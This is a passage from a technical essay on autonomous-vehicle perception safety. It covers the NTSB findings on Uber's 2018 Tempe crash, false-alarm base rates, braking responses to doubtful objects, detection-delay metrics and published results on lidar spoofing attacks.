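| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
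| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; the system recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman early, but the system took another 4.4 seconds to detect the danger. Whenever the system changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not detect that she was moving across the road. It treated "other" objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

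A vote that requires matching classes can lose evidence in the same way as Uber's rule, although Uber did not design that rule to filter out false objects. Suppose a detector labels one object vehicle, other, vehicle, bicycle and other in five successive frames. A 3-of-5 rule that ignores the class confirms the object in the third frame. A rule that counts each class separately does not confirm it in any of the five. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, demonstrated a similar loss on recorded driving data. When they changed a car's label to motorcycle for half a second, the tracker started a new track and dropped the old one with its history. The system then did not predict where the real car was going.

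Uber built in the one-second pause before braking, which it called action suppression, to guard against false alarms. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company feared that the car would make extreme manoeuvres for hazards that did not exist. The pause was meant to let the system verify the hazard and look for another path, or let the operator take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second.

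Even after the pause, the system did not brake hard. Its design allowed emergency braking only if the car could avoid the collision without exceeding a deceleration of 7 m/s² or a rate of change in deceleration of 5 m/s³. If a crash was unavoidable within those limits, the system would not brake hard just to make it less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the pause alone would probably have helped only a little. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Immediate braking at the full 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But with deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed more than a second to reach that level, and the car would still have been going roughly 30 to 35 mph when it reached her position.

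Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations, because the slower car gave her time to move out of its path. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

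The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone, spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. They also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the fact that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

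The investigators accepted that briefly delaying a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. They objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable. The combination left an attentive operator as the main safeguard, and Uber did too little to keep its operators attentive.

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had removed the pause and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It had also raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could change to 20 m/s³, which lets braking reach 7 m/s² in about a third of a second. The updated system kept an object's history when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each car carried two operators.

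Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe, so its statement is weak evidence about faster roads. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That software included many other changes, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

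### When almost every alarm is wrong

The reported rates for PercepGuard, the check that compares an object's motion with its class, are 99% true positives and 5% false positives. If a check with these rates examined a million confirmed tracks, ten of them false, it would flag all or nearly all of the ten. It would also flag 5% of the 999,990 real objects, or about 50,000, so only about one flag in 5,000 would be correct.

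If r is the share of tracks that are false, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = t · r / (t · r + f · (1 − r))

| Share of tracks that are false | Correct flags | Real objects flagged per false one caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 5,050 |

Many experiments resemble the first row because researchers manipulate about half of the samples, as in the ATLAS benchmark. The last row is illustrative because the true share depends on the detector, the tracker and the road. The same check can be much more useful before tracking. About 40% of the PV-RCNN lidar boxes that VaLID examined in its hard setting were false positives, and at that share 93% of the flags would be correct.

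In the last row, for half of the flags to be correct, the check could flag only about one real object in 100,000. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent real tracks with no flags.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

A system can weigh the two possible mistakes against each other. If q is the probability that an object is real, ignoring it has an expected cost of q times the cost of a miss, and reacting to it has an expected cost of 1 − q times the cost of a false reaction. Reacting is therefore cheaper when

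q > cost of a false reaction / (cost of a false reaction + cost of a miss)

If ignoring a real pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should react whenever q, the probability that the object is real, exceeds about 0.1%. In the example with a million tracks, a flagged object still has a 99.98% chance of being real, so deleting it would be a serious mistake. Each flag multiplies the odds that the object is false by 0.99 / 0.05 ≈ 20. Bringing q below 0.1% would take seven independent flags, but repeated flags for one object are rarely independent.

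The same reasoning can set the number of votes. Take a scene with 1,000 empty locations and five real objects, with the earlier rates of 0.05 for false alarms and 0.9 for detections, and independent errors over five looks:

| Looks that must agree, out of 5 | Expected phantoms | Expected misses | Cheapest if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 226 | 0.00005 | more than about 90,000 phantoms |
| 2 | 23 | 0.0023 | about 530 to 90,000 phantoms |
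| 3 | 1.2 | 0.043 | about 3 to 530 phantoms |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.41 | less than about 3 phantoms |

With a cost ratio of 1,000, the best rule needs only two votes, although it accepts 23 phantoms. Braking hard for each one would be unacceptable in practice, which suggests the system needs better evidence or a milder response, as well as a suitable threshold. The calculation also leaves out delay, which is another disadvantage of stricter rules.

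The harm an error causes depends on the situation. Unnecessary braking on an empty road is a nuisance, but with a lorry close behind it can cause a crash. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The published counts don't show whether unnecessary braking played a part, but being hit from behind was a common type of crash for these cars, so any estimate of the harm from false reactions should include it.

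The rule also needs a realistic value for q. A tracker that treats repeated errors as independent doesn't provide one, and changing the costs can't correct that.

### What to do with a doubtful object

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s detects an object 81 m ahead and needs one second, the same length as Uber's pause, to check whether the object is real. The car can brake at up to 7 m/s².

| Response | If the object is real | If it is a phantom |
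|---|---|---|
| Delete it | hits it at 30 m/s | no slowdown |
| Keep driving for one second, then brake fully | hits it at 14 m/s | no slowdown |
| Brake at 3 m/s² for one second, then fully | stops just short | loses 3 m/s |
| Brake fully at once | stops 17 metres short | loses 7 m/s |

Gentle braking avoids the crash here and slows the car by about 7 mph if the object is a phantom, compared with the 10 to 20 mph slowdowns typical of the Tesla complaints. It also makes the check's own false alarms less dangerous. If the check wrongly flags a real pedestrian, the car brakes less hard for a second, whereas a deletion rule would remove the pedestrian from the planner's list. But the right response depends on how much time is left, because the car has to brake fully at once for an object only 64 metres ahead.

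Lowering an object's confidence score keeps it available for later frames, but this helps only if the planner uses the score itself instead of ignoring everything below a fixed threshold.

Waiting a tenth of a second for another scan adds 3 metres of travel at 30 metres per second. A second sensor can help determine whether the object is real, provided it could detect such an object under the current conditions. If it can't resolve the question, the car may have to slow down without knowing. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, suggest slowing down when the lidar data seem unreliable, as human drivers should when they are unsure. They consider the best response an open problem because it depends on the traffic situation.

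### Scores that hide late detections

Average precision treats each frame as a separate image, so it is barely affected by how early a detector finds an object. Mao and colleagues tested this on 120 video clips by deleting the first five detections of every object from a detector's output. Mean average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, but the average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. When they instead raised the confidence of detections made long after an object had appeared, mean average precision rose to 0.70, while the delay barely changed.

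*CaTDet* (2018) points out that an object's first detection matters most for a car's reaction. Later gaps in detection are easier to fill in than a late start. The paper proposes counting the frames from an object's first appearance to its first detection.

A detector can shorten this delay by reporting everything it suspects, so Mao and colleagues measure the delay D at six permitted levels of false positives and combine the results:

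average delay = 1 / mean of [1 / (D + 1)] − 1

If the delay is 9 frames at a strict level and 1 frame at a lenient one, the terms are 0.1 and 0.5, and the result is 2.3 frames. Short delays therefore affect the score most, even if the detector achieves them only when it is allowed to report many false objects. Even the strictest of the six levels allows one false box for every ten real ones, which is far too many for a car that brakes for each. The measure is better for comparing detectors than for judging whether one is fast enough.

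A slow detector may also score well on recorded images even though, in live use, the scene would have changed by the time it delivered a result. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) combines accuracy and latency in one score and shows that a system can sometimes reduce latency by sitting idle, because waiting briefly for a fresh frame can be better than starting work on one that will soon be out of date.

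False objects per frame are also a poor guide to false events per hour. At ten frames a second, a false object in one frame out of 10,000 means 3.6 affected frames an hour. A 3-of-5 rule removes practically all of these frames if they are isolated. If they come in runs of 36, there is only one event in ten hours, but the tracker confirms it and the car may brake. Only long, continuous drives can distinguish the two cases. Showing with 95% confidence that a car brakes for a false object less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of driving without one such event.

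### From a detector's error to the car's behaviour

Tests with fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. An earlier object-hiding attack succeeded only 2.1% of the time against lidars that use patterned pulses as a defence. After Sato and colleagues adapted the attack to this defence, it removed at least 96% of the laser points within a limited field of view.

Testing a detector on its own can overstate the harm from its mistakes, because the rest of the system may correct them. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) therefore argues for measuring outcomes such as collision rates with tracking, planning and control running. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against systems that combine sensors.

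The review also explains why a successful attack on a detector may not affect the car. To cause hard braking, a false object usually has to persist and appear close to the car's path, where dense lidar scans make a real object harder to imitate. Small design choices matter too. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths each object's recorded path and may predict no motion for an object that is barely moving. A slight shift in a parked car's box may therefore have no effect, although the same shift misleads a prediction network tested on its own.

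The rest of the system can also make an error worse. A tracker can fill the gaps between intermittent false detections, and a prediction network can wrongly predict that a distant, falsely detected object will cross the car's path. These conclusions come mostly from expert judgement. For each attack, two researchers drew a diagram of how the error would spread through the system, and 15 specialists each reviewed one diagram. Zhang, Luo and colleagues do not consider the diagrams a substitute for realistic experiments.

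### Attacks on a moving car

Most earlier lidar attacks took place in laboratories or at walking pace. Sato and colleagues tested whether such attacks also work at speed. On a closed road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, and a roadside device attacked the lidar. The table shows how often detection failed at 60 km/h for two newer lidars, the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128, which has patterned pulses. The figures without an attack come from separate runs.

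| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

On the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely down to 20 metres, which is roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. At that speed, a car takes three seconds to go from 70 to 20 metres away, but the tracker that Jia and colleagues examined remembers a lost object for only two seconds. The result for the AT128 is weaker because, at 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack. The two lidars also used different detectors, and there were only four runs at each speed,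 so the table can't show which lidar is safer.

Sato and colleagues also made a false wall appear in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. At 20 to 30 metres, the wall contained about 1,000 laser points on average, five times as many as the CARLO filter's developers assumed an attacker could add. The attack worked on an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. Randomised pulse timing is an effective defence against it.

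To see how a whole vehicle would react, the team let an older version of Autoware drive the car. At up to 15 km/h, the car stopped for the false wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. At up to 5 km/h, it drove into an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. Without the attack, it stopped 7 metres away. The team thinks similar crashes at higher speeds are very likely, but did not test them with Autoware driving.

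These attacks affected only the lidar. Sato and colleagues expect cameras and radar to help, though they don't consider sensor fusion a sufficient defence. The benefit also depends on the voting rule. If the camera and the lidar must both detect an object, hiding a pedestrian from the lidar is enough to remove the pedestrian from the planner's list.
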